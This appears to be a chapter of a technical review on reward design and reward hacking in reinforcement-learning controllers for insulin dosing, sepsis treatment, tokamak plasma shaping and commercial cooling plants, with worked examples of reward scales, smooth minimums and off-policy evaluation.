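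Used alone, this reward would have favoured killing the patient. It is never positive, and a run ends when glucose leaves the range from 10 to 1,000 mg/dL, so a learner can avoid further losses by ending the run early. Keeping glucose at 250 mg/dL forever has a return of about −1,760, whereas death adds no further losses. Fox and colleagues therefore subtracted 100,000 points when a run ended this way. Discounting reduces that penalty to about −5,500 when death is a day away, which is still worse than the return from staying at 250.

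When they adapted a trained controller to a new patient, they dropped the penalty and instead added 100 to every reward. The sensor reports values from 40 to 400, and the highest risk in that range is 84, so every step the patient survived now earned a reward of at least 16. Adding a constant makes no difference when all runs have the same length, but here death ends a run early, so the constant determines whether dying early can give a higher total reward than surviving.

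In simulation, the learned controllers cut the median risk from 8.34 to 4.24 and the total time with low glucose from 4,610 days to 6, compared with existing control algorithms. Fox and colleagues warn that testing the final controller on a handful of runs, as is usual, gave unrealistic estimates. They tested on thousands of simulated days and used separate validation data to choose which trained controller to keep.

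### Health against cost

Pan and colleagues used this simulator for one of their nine proxies, with health risk as the proxy and the expected cost of treatment as the true reward, because a patient with little money may prefer the cheapest plan to the safest one. Cost included insulin, at $0.32 a unit, and emergency visits for low glucose, at $1,350 each. Larger networks reduced the risk but gave more insulin, and their treatment cost more overall.

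At those prices, one avoided visit saves enough to buy about 4,200 units of insulin, which would last 15 weeks for someone who uses 40 units a day. The larger network's treatment must therefore have used more than 4,200 extra units for every visit it prevented. A patient whose insurer pays for insulin would be unlikely to consider that a failure. The paper is also inconsistent about its aim, since its summary table gives the objective as minimising health risk.

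Laidlaw and colleagues reversed the roles of the same two objectives, using cost as the proxy and health risk as the true objective. Their base policy, which imitated a conventional insulin controller, had a true reward of −72.6 (in thousands). Training on cost alone lowered the true reward to −599.0, about eight times as bad, while training directly on health risk gave −43.4.

Small changes in action add up, as with the car braking gently on the ramp. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than usual at each step eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The best limit on departures from the base policy's actions gave −73.4, no better than the base policy, while the best limit on states and actions gave −47.6.

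A controller that spends freely to keep glucose safe is reward hacking in one paper and close to ideal in the other. Both groups correctly applied a reasonable definition of failure, but they disagreed about the true reward, which can't be checked in a simulator. On a real insulin pump, somebody would have to decide whether the patient, the doctor or the insurer sets the objective, and neither group asked any of them. Safety and low cost can also be combined. A patient might want the lowest risk within a monthly budget, which is easier to state as a constraint than as a weight on cost.

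*Flexible Blood Glucose Control* tries to give patients more say in their treatment. It starts with a policy trained on the risk function, then uses ratings from −1 to 1 of how well stretches of treatment fit a patient's own goals. The researchers wrote functions to produce these ratings in the experiments, so the results don't show whether real patients could give consistent ones.

### Learning sepsis treatment from hospital records

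Doctors treating sepsis in intensive care give intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels, but they disagree about how much of each to give and when. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician Learns Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2018) describes a system for making this decision, called the AI Clinician. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues trained it on about 17,000 admissions from an American intensive care database.

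Each patient's record was divided into four-hour blocks, which were sorted into 750 states according to 48 measurements, such as blood pressure and laboratory results. Each action was one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor dose. The reward for a patient's last block was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not, and the reward for every other block was zero.

A reward based on 90-day survival is hard to game, and few people would dispute that survival matters. But it gives a patient who leaves on permanent dialysis the same score as one who recovers fully. It also comes very late. All 18 decisions in a three-day record share one score, even though the patient may have died of cancer or because the family agreed to stop treatment.

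The AI Clinician and the insulin controller both used a discount factor of 0.99. With the AI Clinician's four-hour steps, an outcome a day ahead keeps 94% of its weight, compared with 5.5% for the insulin controller's five-minute steps. The same discount factor can therefore give delayed outcomes very different weights, depending on the step length.

On average, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. The researchers estimated that its policy had a higher value than the doctors', and in a second database from other hospitals, mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched its recommendations. That comparison is limited evidence for the policy, because doctors may give an unusually large dose to a patient who is deteriorating fast, so a gap between the actual and recommended doses can reflect severe illness rather than cause death.

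*Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" Learn Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care?* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019) examined the system's recommendations for individual patients and disputed the claim that it had learned optimal treatment. *Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) used a learned model of sepsis treatment to simulate what would happen to patients under the model's own policy, and compared the results with what had happened in hospital. The model was biased towards predicting discharge. Its policy favoured high vasopressor doses, possibly because few patients in the data had received them, and the model predicted that some patients would go home without first coming off the drugs. A clinician can immediately recognise that as impossible, but the error is not visible in an average return.

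In *Assuring the Safety of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), who included members of the original team, had clinicians define four hazardous situations in sepsis treatment. The AI Clinician made fewer hazardous decisions than doctors in three of them, with no significant difference in the fourth. The researchers then modified the reward to discourage such decisions and retrained the system. It became safer without losing performance, though performance was still estimated from old records.

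### Judging a policy by other doctors' decisions

Nobody can ethically let an untested policy treat patients just to see how many survive. Researchers instead use off-policy evaluation, which estimates the value of one policy from data that another policy produced. A common method gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to act as the new policy would have:

$$\hat V = \frac{\sum_i w_i G_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

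$G_i$ is the return for patient $i$. The weight $w_i$ is a product of ratios, one for each decision in that patient's record. Each ratio is the probability that the new policy $\pi$ would choose the recorded action, divided by the probability $b$ that doctors would choose it. Researchers have to estimate $b$ from the same records.

The weights multiply across a patient's decisions, which can make the estimate unusable. Suppose the new policy allows only one dose at each decision, and doctors pick that dose half the time. A record with 18 matching decisions gets a weight of $2^{18}$, or 262,144, and a record with even one mismatch gets zero. Only one patient in 262,144 would match throughout, so a database of 17,000 admissions would probably contain none. If doctors agreed with the policy 90% of the time, about 15% of patients would match and the estimate would be usable. The method therefore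 works best for policies that barely differ from current practice, which also have the least to offer. Researchers often soften the new policy so that it occasionally chooses other doses. This avoids weights of exactly zero, but a few patients can still dominate the estimate.

The effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$, falls when a few patients carry most of the weight. If 1,000 patients each have a weight of 1 and one more has a weight of 1,000, the effective sample size is about 4. In *Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Gottesman and colleagues (2019) urge researchers to check this number before drawing conclusions from what looks like a large database. They also ask whether the learner had access to every variable that influenced the doctors' decisions.

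More patients would not solve that second problem. Imagine 200 patients who look identical in the records, although doctors at the bedside can see that half of them are much sicker. The doctors give a drug to most of the sicker patients and few of the others, and the drug helps both groups:

| | Sicker patients | Less sick patients | Overall death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 80 treated, 40% die | 20 treated, 8% die | 33.6% |
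| No drug | 20 untreated, 50% die | 80 untreated, 10% die | 18% |

Treating everyone would reduce deaths from 30% to 24%. But off-policy evaluation uses a single state in which 33.6% of treated patients and 18% of untreated patients died, so its estimates would favor withholding the drug. A perfectly specified reward for survival doesn't help, because the error is in the estimate of the drug's effect.

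Choosing between policies makes the bias worse. Komorowski and colleagues built 500 candidate models and kept the one with the highest cautious estimate of its value. The highest of 500 noisy estimates is likely to be inflated by chance, which is Goodhart's law applied to the test instead of the reward. They also tested on a second database, which reduces this problem but not the bias from unrecorded symptoms.

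In a large 2025 study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues learned a rule for a narrower decision, when to add vasopressin as a second vasopressor for patients already receiving norepinephrine. Doctors had started vasopressin in 31% of patients. The rule would have started it in 87%, typically at a lower dose of norepinephrine than doctors did. Off-policy evaluation gave the rule a higher expected return than the doctors' decisions. After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when treatment had resembled the rule. A single yes-or-no decision is easier to evaluate than 25 dose combinations, and a doctor can inspect the rule. But the evidence is still retrospective, and a rule that differs so much from current practice needs a randomised trial.

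Prospective tests are easier for insulin because doctors can measure the result within hours and step in. In *Optimized Glycemic Control of Type 2 Diabetes with Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried a learned dosing system on 16 hospital patients. Average daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L (about 200 to 155 mg/dL). The trial had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the fall came from the system rather than ordinary hospital care.

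### Learning a reward from comparisons

If clinicians can't write down the right reward, they may still be able to say which of two courses of treatment they prefer. The standard way to turn such choices into a reward is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that people usually choose the trajectory with the higher return, and do so more reliably when the gap is large:

$$P(\tau_1 \text{ preferred to } \tau_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(G(\tau_1) - G(\tau_2))}}$$

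If one day of treatment has a return of −3.0 and another has a return of −5.2, the gap is 2.2 and, under the model, a person chooses the first with probability $1/(1 + e^{-2.2})$, or 0.90. Halving the gap reduces the probability to 0.75, and at a gap of zero it is 0.5. A learning algorithm starts with an arbitrary reward function, usually a neural network, and adjusts it to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

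The formula uses only differences in return. Adding 100 points to every step doesn't change the probability of any choice between two equally long runs, so the learner can't infer from those choices whether a run that ends early should score well or badly. In the insulin simulator, how early endings were scored determined whether the controller kept the patient alive.

Learning a whole reward function this way also takes many judgments, and some of what is learned is already in the designer's handwritten reward. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) therefore keep the handwritten reward and learn only a correction to it.

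### Repairing a faulty reward

The repaired reward is the original proxy plus a correction $g$, which is a neural network:

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

The correction starts at zero. In each round, the program trains a policy on the current reward and runs it alongside a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few expert demonstrations. A judge compares runs from the two policies, and the program refits the correction to all the judgments collected so far.

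A wrongly ranked pair can be fixed by raising the reward of the better run or lowering that of the worse one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues favour lowering, arguing that most known cases of reward hacking involve a proxy that rewards something too highly, such as the targets in the boat race. Their training penalises any correction to the reward of the preferred run if the proxy ranked the pair wrongly, and of either run if it ranked the pair correctly. These penalties weaken as the proxy's ranking agrees with more of the judgments.

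Suppose a proxy scores treatments A, B and C at 10, 8 and 3, but B is actually best, C is acceptable and A is harmful. The reference policy always gives C. The learner first chooses A, the judge prefers C, and the correction lowers A's score below 3. The learner then chooses B, after a single judgment. If the method had instead raised C's score above A's, the learner might have settled on C and never tried B.

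The same caution can keep the learner from finding a better treatment. Suppose there is also a treatment D that is better than B but has a proxy score of only 2. The learner chooses B, and the judge prefers B to C. The proxy already ranks B above C, so it isn't corrected and the learner never tries D. The paper's theory includes an extra exploration step for such cases, but the experiments left it out because the calculation is intractable in complex simulators.

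The researchers tested the method on traffic, pandemic policy, blood glucose and the tomato-watering grid. For glucose, the proxy was cost and the true reward was health risk, as in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments. They compared it with:

- learning a reward from scratch from preferences;
- learning a correction without the new penalties, from pairs of runs that the current policy produced;
- training on the faulty proxy while limiting departures from the reference policy;
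- combining such a limit with a learned reward or a learned correction.

They used the true reward to help choose the limits, which favoured those competitors. Even so, over nine repetitions, the repair method significantly beat every competitor at some stage in all the tasks except traffic, and no competitor significantly beat it in any task once feedback had begun. After two corrections, it performed much better than the alternatives in three tasks and about as well as learning from scratch in traffic.

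Even "few preferences" can mean thousands of judgments. Each round of the glucose task compared each of 39 runs from one policy with each of 39 runs from the other, which took 1,521 judgments, or 3,042 over two rounds. A clinician who spent one minute on each judgment would need about 51 hours. Ranking the 78 runs in a round once would presumably take much less time than judging every pair. The pandemic task used 6,241 judgments a round, and the traffic and tomato tasks used 361 each.

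The program, rather than clinicians, generated these judgments from the true reward with the Bradley–Terry formula. The study therefore assumes that judges already share one objective, health risk, and leaves open whose objective that should be. The researchers split the 20-day glucose runs into thirds of nearly a week, but with a discount factor of 0.99 per five-minute step, the first day carries about 94% of the weight. A patient's collapse on day four would barely affect the judgment, whereas a doctor would treat it as serious.

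In the tomato task, the method coped with slightly noisier judgments but did worse when the researchers doubled the noise parameter. At that setting, a pair previously judged correctly 90% of the time is judged correctly 75% of the time. The method also failed in this task when the starting reward was a random network, because there was nothing useful to repair. The theory guarantees only that the final policy is at least as good as the reference policy once learning settles. The proof assumes noise-free judgments on every possible pair of runs, which the experiments did not have.

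The most worrying result for medicine is that new policies trained on the repaired glucose reward did well at first but deteriorated when training continued far beyond the amount used during the repair. In the traffic and pandemic tasks, performance held steady or improved with longer training. The researchers suggest training new policies for the same number of steps as during the repair. This in effect makes the length of training part of the reward's specification, and a hospital that later bought a better optimiser would have to collect new judgments.

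Each round also requires running the current policy, which may be harmful, to find out what is wrong with it. This is acceptable with simulated diabetes patients. For sepsis, the available evidence is a record of what doctors chose to do, and no hospital could allow the runs that would reveal a faulty reward.

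## Fusion plasma control, where many aims become one number

The insulin controllers had one quantity to keep in range, but a fusion controller has to keep dozens on target at once, including the plasma's current, position and shape. The learner still needs a single reward at each step, so the designer has to decide how an error of 3 centimetres compares with an error of 5,000 amperes, and whether success on one aim can make up for failure on another.

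### What the controller has to do

A tokamak uses magnetic fields to hold plasma, a very hot, electrically charged gas, away from the walls of its ring-shaped vessel. Stretching the plasma vertically helps it keep its heat but makes it unstable, so a small drift up or down can grow within milliseconds. If the controller fails to correct the drift, the plasma can collapse, an event called a disruption, which may damage the machine.

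Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, trained neural networks to control TCV, a Swiss research tokamak with a vessel 1.5 metres high and about half a metre wide. Ten thousand times a second, a network receives 92 measurements (34 of magnetic flux, 38 of the local magnetic field, and 20 of coil currents) together with the current targets, and sets a voltage for each of 19 coil circuits. Conventional control divides this work among several feedback loops and a program that estimates the plasma's shape from the magnetic measurements. Engineers must redesign much of this conventional system for each new plasma shape.

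The targets usually include the plasma current and 32 points on the plasma's edge. Many experiments also need an X-point, a place where the edge crosses itself. An X-point sets the edge of a "diverted" plasma and steers escaping particles to a chosen part of the vessel, while a "limited" plasma touches the wall. No sensor measures the edge directly, so the reward uses the simulator's value.

Degrave and colleagues trained the policy entirely in simulation and did no further tuning. In one experiment on the real machine, it took a plasma through several shapes with average errors of 0.62 kiloamperes (kA) in current and 0.75 cm in shape. They considered errors of 5 kA and 2 cm reasonable. In another experiment, they held two plasmas in the vessel for 200 milliseconds, using a reward that covered each plasma's position and current but not its shape.

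Leaving aims out of the reward also had an unintended effect on the plasma's shape. When the reward covered only position and current, the policy made the plasma rounder, which removed the vertical instability. This is a sensible solution unless the experimenters wanted a stretched plasma and left that aim out of the reward.

### From errors to scores

The reward calculation starts by converting each error into a score between 0 and 1. Tracey and colleagues set two reference errors for each aim. An error at or below the "good" value scores 1, and an error equal to the "bad" value scores 0.1. For an error $e$,

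$$\text{score} = \min\left(1,\ \frac{2}{1 + 19^{\,q}}\right), \qquad q = \frac{e - \text{good}}{\text{bad} - \text{good}}$$

Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) used this form for a different tokamak. The formula printed by Tracey and colleagues swaps the good and bad ends, contrary to their description.

For the plasma's edge, the 2022 reward used a good value of 0.5 cm and a bad value of 5 cm. Tracey and colleagues also tried a tighter scale, with values of 0 and 2.5 cm:

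| Error | Score on the loose scale | Score on the tight scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 cm | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 1 cm | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| 2.5 cm | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| 5 cm | 0.10 | 0.006 |
| 10 cm | 0.004 | 0.00002 |

On the loose scale, a controller with an error of 0.5 cm already receives the full reward. On the tight scale, a controller early in training that cuts its error from 10 cm to 5 cm gains less than 0.006 in reward, which is hardly enough to guide its learning.

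Tracey and colleagues note that, in theory, many choices of scale should lead to roughly the same best policy, because a smaller error never scores worse. The choice can still change which controller ranks higher when scores are added up over time. Suppose one controller is off by 0.5 cm at each of two steps, while another is exact at one step and off by 1 cm at the other. The first controller scores higher on the loose scale, 2.00 to 1.84, but lower on the tight scale, 1.43 to 1.47.

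The effect on learning was much larger. In a simulated task where the plasma started in the right shape and only had to keep it, the tight scale cut the average edge error from 0.57 cm to 0.20 cm. A harder task required the learner to create two X-points and bring them together into a configuration known as a snowflake. Learners that used a tight scale for the X-points from the start often failed to put the second X-point in place. Their average X-point error was 1.20 cm, compared with 0.67 cm on the loose scale, and their edge error was four times as large.

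Training on the loose scale first and then continuing on the tight one reduced the X-point error to 0.29 cm. With the same amount of extra training on the loose scale, the error fell only to 0.54 cm, so the change of reward accounted for much of the gain.

Tracey and colleagues also tried tightening the scale gradually in the easier task, but this did not significantly improve on the loose scale. They suspect that the network that predicts future reward could not keep up with the changing reward. Knox and colleagues had suggested a similar schedule for driving, with a collision penalty that rises as the car improves. The plasma results are a reason to try a few separate stages of training instead, but they are not conclusive, because the gradual and two-stage methods were never compared on the same task.

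### Combining the scores

The next step combines the scores into one number. With a plain average, a controller that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 gets 0.63, more than the 0.60 for one that scores 0.6 on every aim. A learner could therefore make up for failing at one aim by doing well on the others. In a tokamak this makes little sense, because an accurate plasma current does not compensate for plasma touching the wrong part of the wall.

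Tracey and colleagues instead use a smooth minimum, which stays close to the lowest score:

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, x_i\, e^{\alpha x_i}}{\sum_i w_i\, e^{\alpha x_i}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the score for aim $i$, $w_i$ is its importance, and $\alpha$ is a negative number that sets how strongly the worst score dominates. (They call the function SmoothMax, which is what it computes when $\alpha$ is positive.) For scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 with equal importance and $\alpha = -5$,

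$$S = \frac{2 \times 0.9 \times e^{-4.5} + 0.1 \times e^{-0.5}}{2 \times e^{-4.5} + e^{-0.5}} = \frac{0.0806}{0.6287} \approx 0.13$$

The controller that scores 0.6 on everything still gets 0.60, so it now wins easily. At $\alpha = 0$ the formula is a plain average, and at $\alpha = -1$ the first controller gets 0.48.

The drawback is a weaker signal about every aim except the worst. In the snowflake task, improving the plasma's edge might have helped the learner discover how to form the X-points, but the X-point score was close to zero and dominated the total, so a better edge barely raised the reward. Tracey and colleagues attribute this to the combination of a tight scale and a strongly negative $\alpha$.

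The formula also has a flaw that follows from its algebra. If the two good scores fall from 0.9 to 0.5 while the bad one stays at 0.1, the combined score *rises* from 0.13 to 0.19. The slope of $S$ with respect to any one score is proportional to

$$1 + \alpha\,(x_i - S)$$

At $\alpha = -5$, this is negative whenever a score is more than 0.2 above the combined score, so raising that score lowers the reward. The flaw is harmless if the controller can eventually do well on every aim, because perfect scores still give the maximum of 1. Tracey and colleagues observe that progress on one plasma aim usually helps the others. But if one target is out of reach, the learner can gain by doing worse on the others. A designer can avoid this with a geometric mean, which Degrave and colleagues list as an alternative. It gives 0.43 for the first set of scores and 0.29 for the second, and it always rises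 when any score rises, provided none is zero.

Whichever formula the designer chooses, the scales determine which aim counts as worst. If an error of 5 cm and an error of 20 kA both score 0.1, the designer has rated them as equally bad, and the smooth minimum will push the learner to balance them accordingly.

### Sharper rewards on the real machine

The tight scale did not keep its advantage when Tracey and colleagues moved from simulation to TCV. For the task of holding a fixed shape, they compared an older controller, an updated one trained on the loose scale, and one trained on the tight scale:

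| Controller | Edge error in simulation | Edge error on TCV |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 0.69 cm | 1.21 cm |
| Updated, loose scale | 0.35 cm | 0.70 cm |
| Updated, tight scale | 0.18 cm | 0.86 cm |

The tight scale halved the error in simulation but increased it on the machine. Each TCV figure comes from a single discharge, so the difference between the last two could be chance. Tracey and colleagues offer another explanation. The plasma's electrical resistance in the last discharge was near the edge of the range they had used in training, and the more precise controller may have performed less well under those conditions. Its error started low and grew during the discharge. They conclude that, for this task, reducing the simulated error further would bring little benefit until the simulator matches the machine more closely.

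The snowflake result was better, with the average X-point error on TCV falling from 3.66 cm in the 2022 experiment to 1.74 cm, a reduction of 52% (the paper's text says 59.7%). But 0.58 seconds after the learned controller took over, the plasma began to oscillate vertically and disrupted. The error figure covers only the period before that, so it does not reflect the loss of the plasma.

Some errors could be reduced without changing the reward. The 2022 controllers held the plasma current slightly off target for long periods. The network used only the latest measurements, so it could not detect persistent errors. Tracey and colleagues added the running average of the plasma current error to its inputs, much as a conventional controller accumulates past error. In simulation, this removed most of the bias but slightly increased the shape errors.

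DIII-D, a larger tokamak in San Diego, provides more evidence about the gap between simulation and machine. In a 2026 journal article, Subbotin and colleagues report replacing its standard shape control with a network that reads the magnetic sensors and commands 18 coils 4,000 times a second. Their reward scores the plasma's edge, its centre and the X-point, with a good value of 0 and a bad value of 8 cm, and combines the scores using a smooth minimum with a parameter of −5.

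The researchers trained their first controllers on simulated plasmas that had no external heating and cooled during each run. One of these controllers later controlled a real plasma with more heating than its reference case. It kept the centre in place, but the outer edge moved noticeably closer to the wall. For the second series, the researchers held temperature and density constant within each training run and varied them widely between runs. With these controllers, the centre and X-point did not visibly move when the heating power varied. Since the paper describes a single reward, the improvement seems to have come from the training conditions.

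In the second series, one of the controllers kept the average edge error mostly below 1.2 cm over 11 discharges, and the centre usually within 0.7 cm of its target. The X-point was typically off by 0.4 cm horizontally but 4 cm vertically. A smooth minimum is meant to prevent this kind of imbalance, but it can only balance errors that occur in training. Subbotin and colleagues attribute the vertical error to the distribution of current near the plasma's edge, which they did not control in training.

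The figures cover the last 100 milliseconds of each controller's operation, which leaves out the initial adjustment. An average over the whole edge can also hide a local problem. If 30 of 32 points were off by 0.5 cm and the other two by 8 cm, the average would be 0.97 cm, even though the plasma might be dangerously close to the wall at those two points. The TCV reward combines the errors of individual points with the smooth function instead of a plain average, so such a bulge lowers the reward more.

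### A bonus for reaching the next phase

Learners have difficulty discovering how to form an X-point because they must first control a limited plasma for hundreds of steps. In one of Tracey and colleagues' tasks, learners reached a return of about 80 out of 100 and stayed there for days of training. They controlled the plasma well but never diverted it, and someone looking only at the return might have thought 80 was a good result.

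They solved this without changing the reward, by starting some simulated runs partway through the discharge so that the learner trained on the difficult part from the beginning. With the discharge split into three, learners reached a return of 96 in about 10 hours instead of 40. However, coil currents reset at the start of each part, so a learner might exploit the split by driving the coils hard, since the run would end before they reached their limits. Other runs therefore covered the whole discharge. A controller trained this way worked on TCV with no noticeable side effects.

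A bonus is the more direct approach. Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, trained a controller for EAST, a Chinese tokamak, to help researchers plan discharges. They tested it only in simulation. The controller takes over a small, round plasma with a current of about 40 kA, raises the current to between 200 and 350 kA, enlarges the plasma and forms two X-points. It adjusts the coil currents and the gas supply every millisecond for up to 1.2 seconds.

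The reward is a smooth minimum of the scores, again at −5, with an extra point per step once the plasma is in the diverted phase. The smooth minimum never exceeds 1, so even a poorly controlled diverted plasma gets at least as much reward per step as a perfect limited one. The discount factor is 0.99. Over an endless run, a perfect limited plasma has a return of 100. A controller that scores nothing for $n$ steps and then holds a perfect diverted plasma has a return of $200 \times 0.99^n$, which is more than 100 when $n$ is at most 68. The learner can therefore ignore its other targets for up to 68 milliseconds to reach the next phase and still get a higher return, provided it stays within the tolerances that end a run. Adishchev and colleagues intended some of this, and wrote that the bonus allows short deviations in shape and position.

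The controller used that freedom to stretch the plasma much faster than its targets specified. In three example runs, the X-points appeared after about 0.2 seconds, when the plasma was already 1.8 times as tall as it was wide. A steady change from a round plasma to the final target at 0.6 seconds would have given a ratio of about 1.3 by then. The current when the X-points appeared was about 100 kA in all three runs, whatever the final target. The bonus also requires a current above 100 kA, so the controller seems to have formed the X-points almost as soon as they could earn the bonus.

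Adishchev and colleagues argue that the unusual shape may make the transition smoother and more stable. They saw the same behaviour in almost every version they trained, but that would also happen if the bonus alone were responsible. Training with a smaller bonus, or one that starts at a scheduled time, would help separate the two explanations, because some of the stretching should remain if it has a physical benefit. The researchers deliberately left the timing to the controller, so an early transition isn't necessarily a fault. An engineer who needed the planned shape at every moment, however, would have to change the reward.

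The scales in this reward are also very loose. An X-point error of $d$ cm scores $1/(1 + (d/30)^2)$, and a run ends if the error exceeds 20 cm, so the X-point score can't fall below 0.69. At the typical error of 8 cm the score is 0.93, and halving the error would add only 0.05. Adishchev and colleagues say that a conventional controller can be more accurate, and that tighter scales and longer training could improve theirs.

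### A test on 1,024 scenarios

Adishchev and colleagues tested the controller on 1,024 combinations of targets to find out where it works. They varied 11 quantities, including the current, the density, the plasma's size and the positions of the X-points. They chose the combinations with a Sobol sequence, which spreads points more evenly than random sampling.

| Target current | Scenarios | Formed a diverted plasma | Held it for 0.5 s | Held it to the end |
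|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200–250 kA | 341 | 100% | 85% | 73% |
| 250–300 kA | 341 | 98% | 84% | 74% |
| 300–350 kA | 342 | 59% | 33% | 28% |
| All | 1,024 | 86% | 67% | 58% |

The paper's 86% success rate counts every scenario in which the plasma became diverted at any point. The 58% that stayed diverted to the end seems more relevant for planning a discharge. The paper also describes all scenarios below 300 kA as reliably reachable, but more than a quarter of them lost the diverted plasma before the end.

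Most failures occurred when the target current was high and the plasma was small. Adishchev and colleagues fitted a line separating successes from failures. It implies that a 350 kA plasma needs a minor radius (roughly half its width) of at least about 34 cm, while at 300 kA every size they tested should work. They believe the failed combinations may be impossible without external heating. The test alone cannot confirm this, because a controller that has not learned enough would fail in the same way. Distinguishing the two explanations would require a different controller or a physical calculation of what the coils can do.

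A thousand scenarios cover 11 dimensions only sparsely. Dividing each range into a low half and a high half gives $2^{11}$, or 2,048, combinations, so at least half of them contained no test. Each scenario ran once, from the same starting plasma, with every target due at 0.6 seconds. The test helps map which targets the controller can reach. It provides much less evidence about how the controller would respond to a faulty sensor or an unusual starting plasma, and it is far from a proof over all inputs.

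### Changing the reward or the permitted actions

In a 2023 interview that Dharna and colleagues reproduce, Martin Riedmiller, one of the leaders of the TCV project, described an early controller that kept the plasma stable with coils intended for another purpose. The physicists were surprised that it worked at all, but they were also worried, because using the coils this way put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine and might eventually have broken it. Nobody had thought to rule out such a controller because no engineer would have designed one.

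The physicists asked the team not to use that strategy again. The team removed the coils from the controller's permitted actions and retrained it, and the new controller also held the plasma.

They could have added a score for mechanical strain instead, but someone would have had to decide how much strain to accept in exchange for a steadier plasma. A smooth minimum would also have given the learner little reason to keep strain very low. At $\alpha = -5$, once the strain score was 0.2 above the combined score, reducing the strain further would have lowered the reward. Removing the coils avoids both problems, and it also works in situations that never came up in training, where a learned preference might fail.

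Removing an action makes sense when no benefit could justify it and the designer can identify it in advance, without knowing the state of the plasma. However, the controller also loses any good uses of that action. Degrave and colleagues found, for instance, that their policies combined two groups of coils to drive the plasma current, where conventional designs usually keep the groups separate. They saw this as an advantage of the method. Restricting every coil to its traditional job would have prevented both the harmful strategy and this useful one.

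When a behavior is harmful only in some situations, the reward is the better place to deal with it. TCV's power supplies can stick at zero when a coil current changes direction and the controller commands too little voltage. The designers couldn't forbid currents from crossing zero, because many plasma shapes require it. Instead, they gave less reward for currents near zero during training, and the policy learned to apply more voltage when a current crossed zero.

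The EAST controller uses several methods to keep the central solenoid, the stack of coils that drives the plasma current, from doing too much of the shaping. Its actions move three pairs of solenoid coils together. A score falls as the solenoid currents spread apart, and the run ends if the spread grows by more than 9.5 kA. Ending the run early reduces the total reward because every step earns a positive reward. In the insulin simulator, where rewards were negative, the designers had to add a large penalty to get the same effect.

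Engineers can also limit commands after they leave the policy. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues, 2025) describes software that ran a learned heating controller on the real tokamak. Every 50 milliseconds, the controller requested power from particle beams and microwaves to follow a target for the plasma's pressure. The software kept each request within a fixed minimum and maximum before passing it on. The paper shows recordings from one discharge but gives no tracking errors, so it demonstrates that the arrangement runs in practice but not how accurate the controller was.

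Such limits apply to commands, but the dangers in a tokamak usually lie in the state of the plasma. Every coil voltage can be within its range while the plasma drifts into the wall. When a required measurement fails, the DIII-D software issues no new command, and Rothstein and colleagues acknowledge that doing nothing can sometimes be more dangerous than a bad action. Degrave and colleagues do not guarantee that their policies will avoid disruptions, even though training heavily penalised disruptions. For a tokamak that could not tolerate a disruption, they recommend a simpler backup controller or an automatic shutdown system.

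## Cooling plants, where limits must hold while energy is saved

A tokamak controller can keep every command within its permitted range and still lose the plasma. Cooling plants have the same problem, though it develops more slowly. The aim is simply to use less electricity, but the plant must also keep its water cold enough and its machines within safe limits. A controller can be certain of obeying only the limits on its own commands.

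### Two live trials

In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Luo, Paduraru and colleagues tested a learned controller on two working plants. One cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other cooled a building with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic. In such a plant, chillers cool water, pumps send it round the building, and cooling towers outside release the heat. The researchers came from DeepMind, Google and Trane Technologies, which provides building management systems.

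Every five minutes, the controller read 50 measurements and chose 12 settings, such as the target water temperature for each chiller and the number of pumps to run. The reward was minus the energy the plant used in those five minutes. On its own, this reward is highest when everything is switched off, so every other requirement for cooling had to go into the limits. The researchers, Trane and the building managers came up with 83 limits. Of these, 59 applied to the settings, such as a maximum target temperature for a chiller, and 24 applied to sensor readings, such as the temperature of the water supplied to the building.

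The controller generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that met all 59 limits on settings. Ten neural networks then predicted how much energy each combination would use over the next 15 minutes and the highest or lowest value each limited reading would reach. The controller discarded any combination whose predicted readings broke a limit, allowing a margin that grew with the networks' disagreement. It usually picked the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, but one time in twenty it tried one with less certain predictions to learn from the result.

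For three months at each site, the learned controller and Trane's rule-based controller ran the plant on alternate days. The researchers excluded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and similar load (the amount of heat to remove). Without this matching, a difference in conditions could look like an energy saving. Suppose both controllers use 100 kW in cool hours and 200 kW in hot ones. If 60% of the learned controller's hours were cool but only 40% of the other's, they would average 140 and 160 kW, an apparent saving of 12.5% even though the controllers were equally good.

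In a comparison of matched hours, the learned controller saved about 9% of the energy on the campus and 13% in the mixed-use building. It broke the limits on readings about as often as the rule-based controller. Part of the saving came from running the cooling towers harder. This used more power in the towers but sent colder water to the chillers, which cut the chillers' power use by a larger amount.

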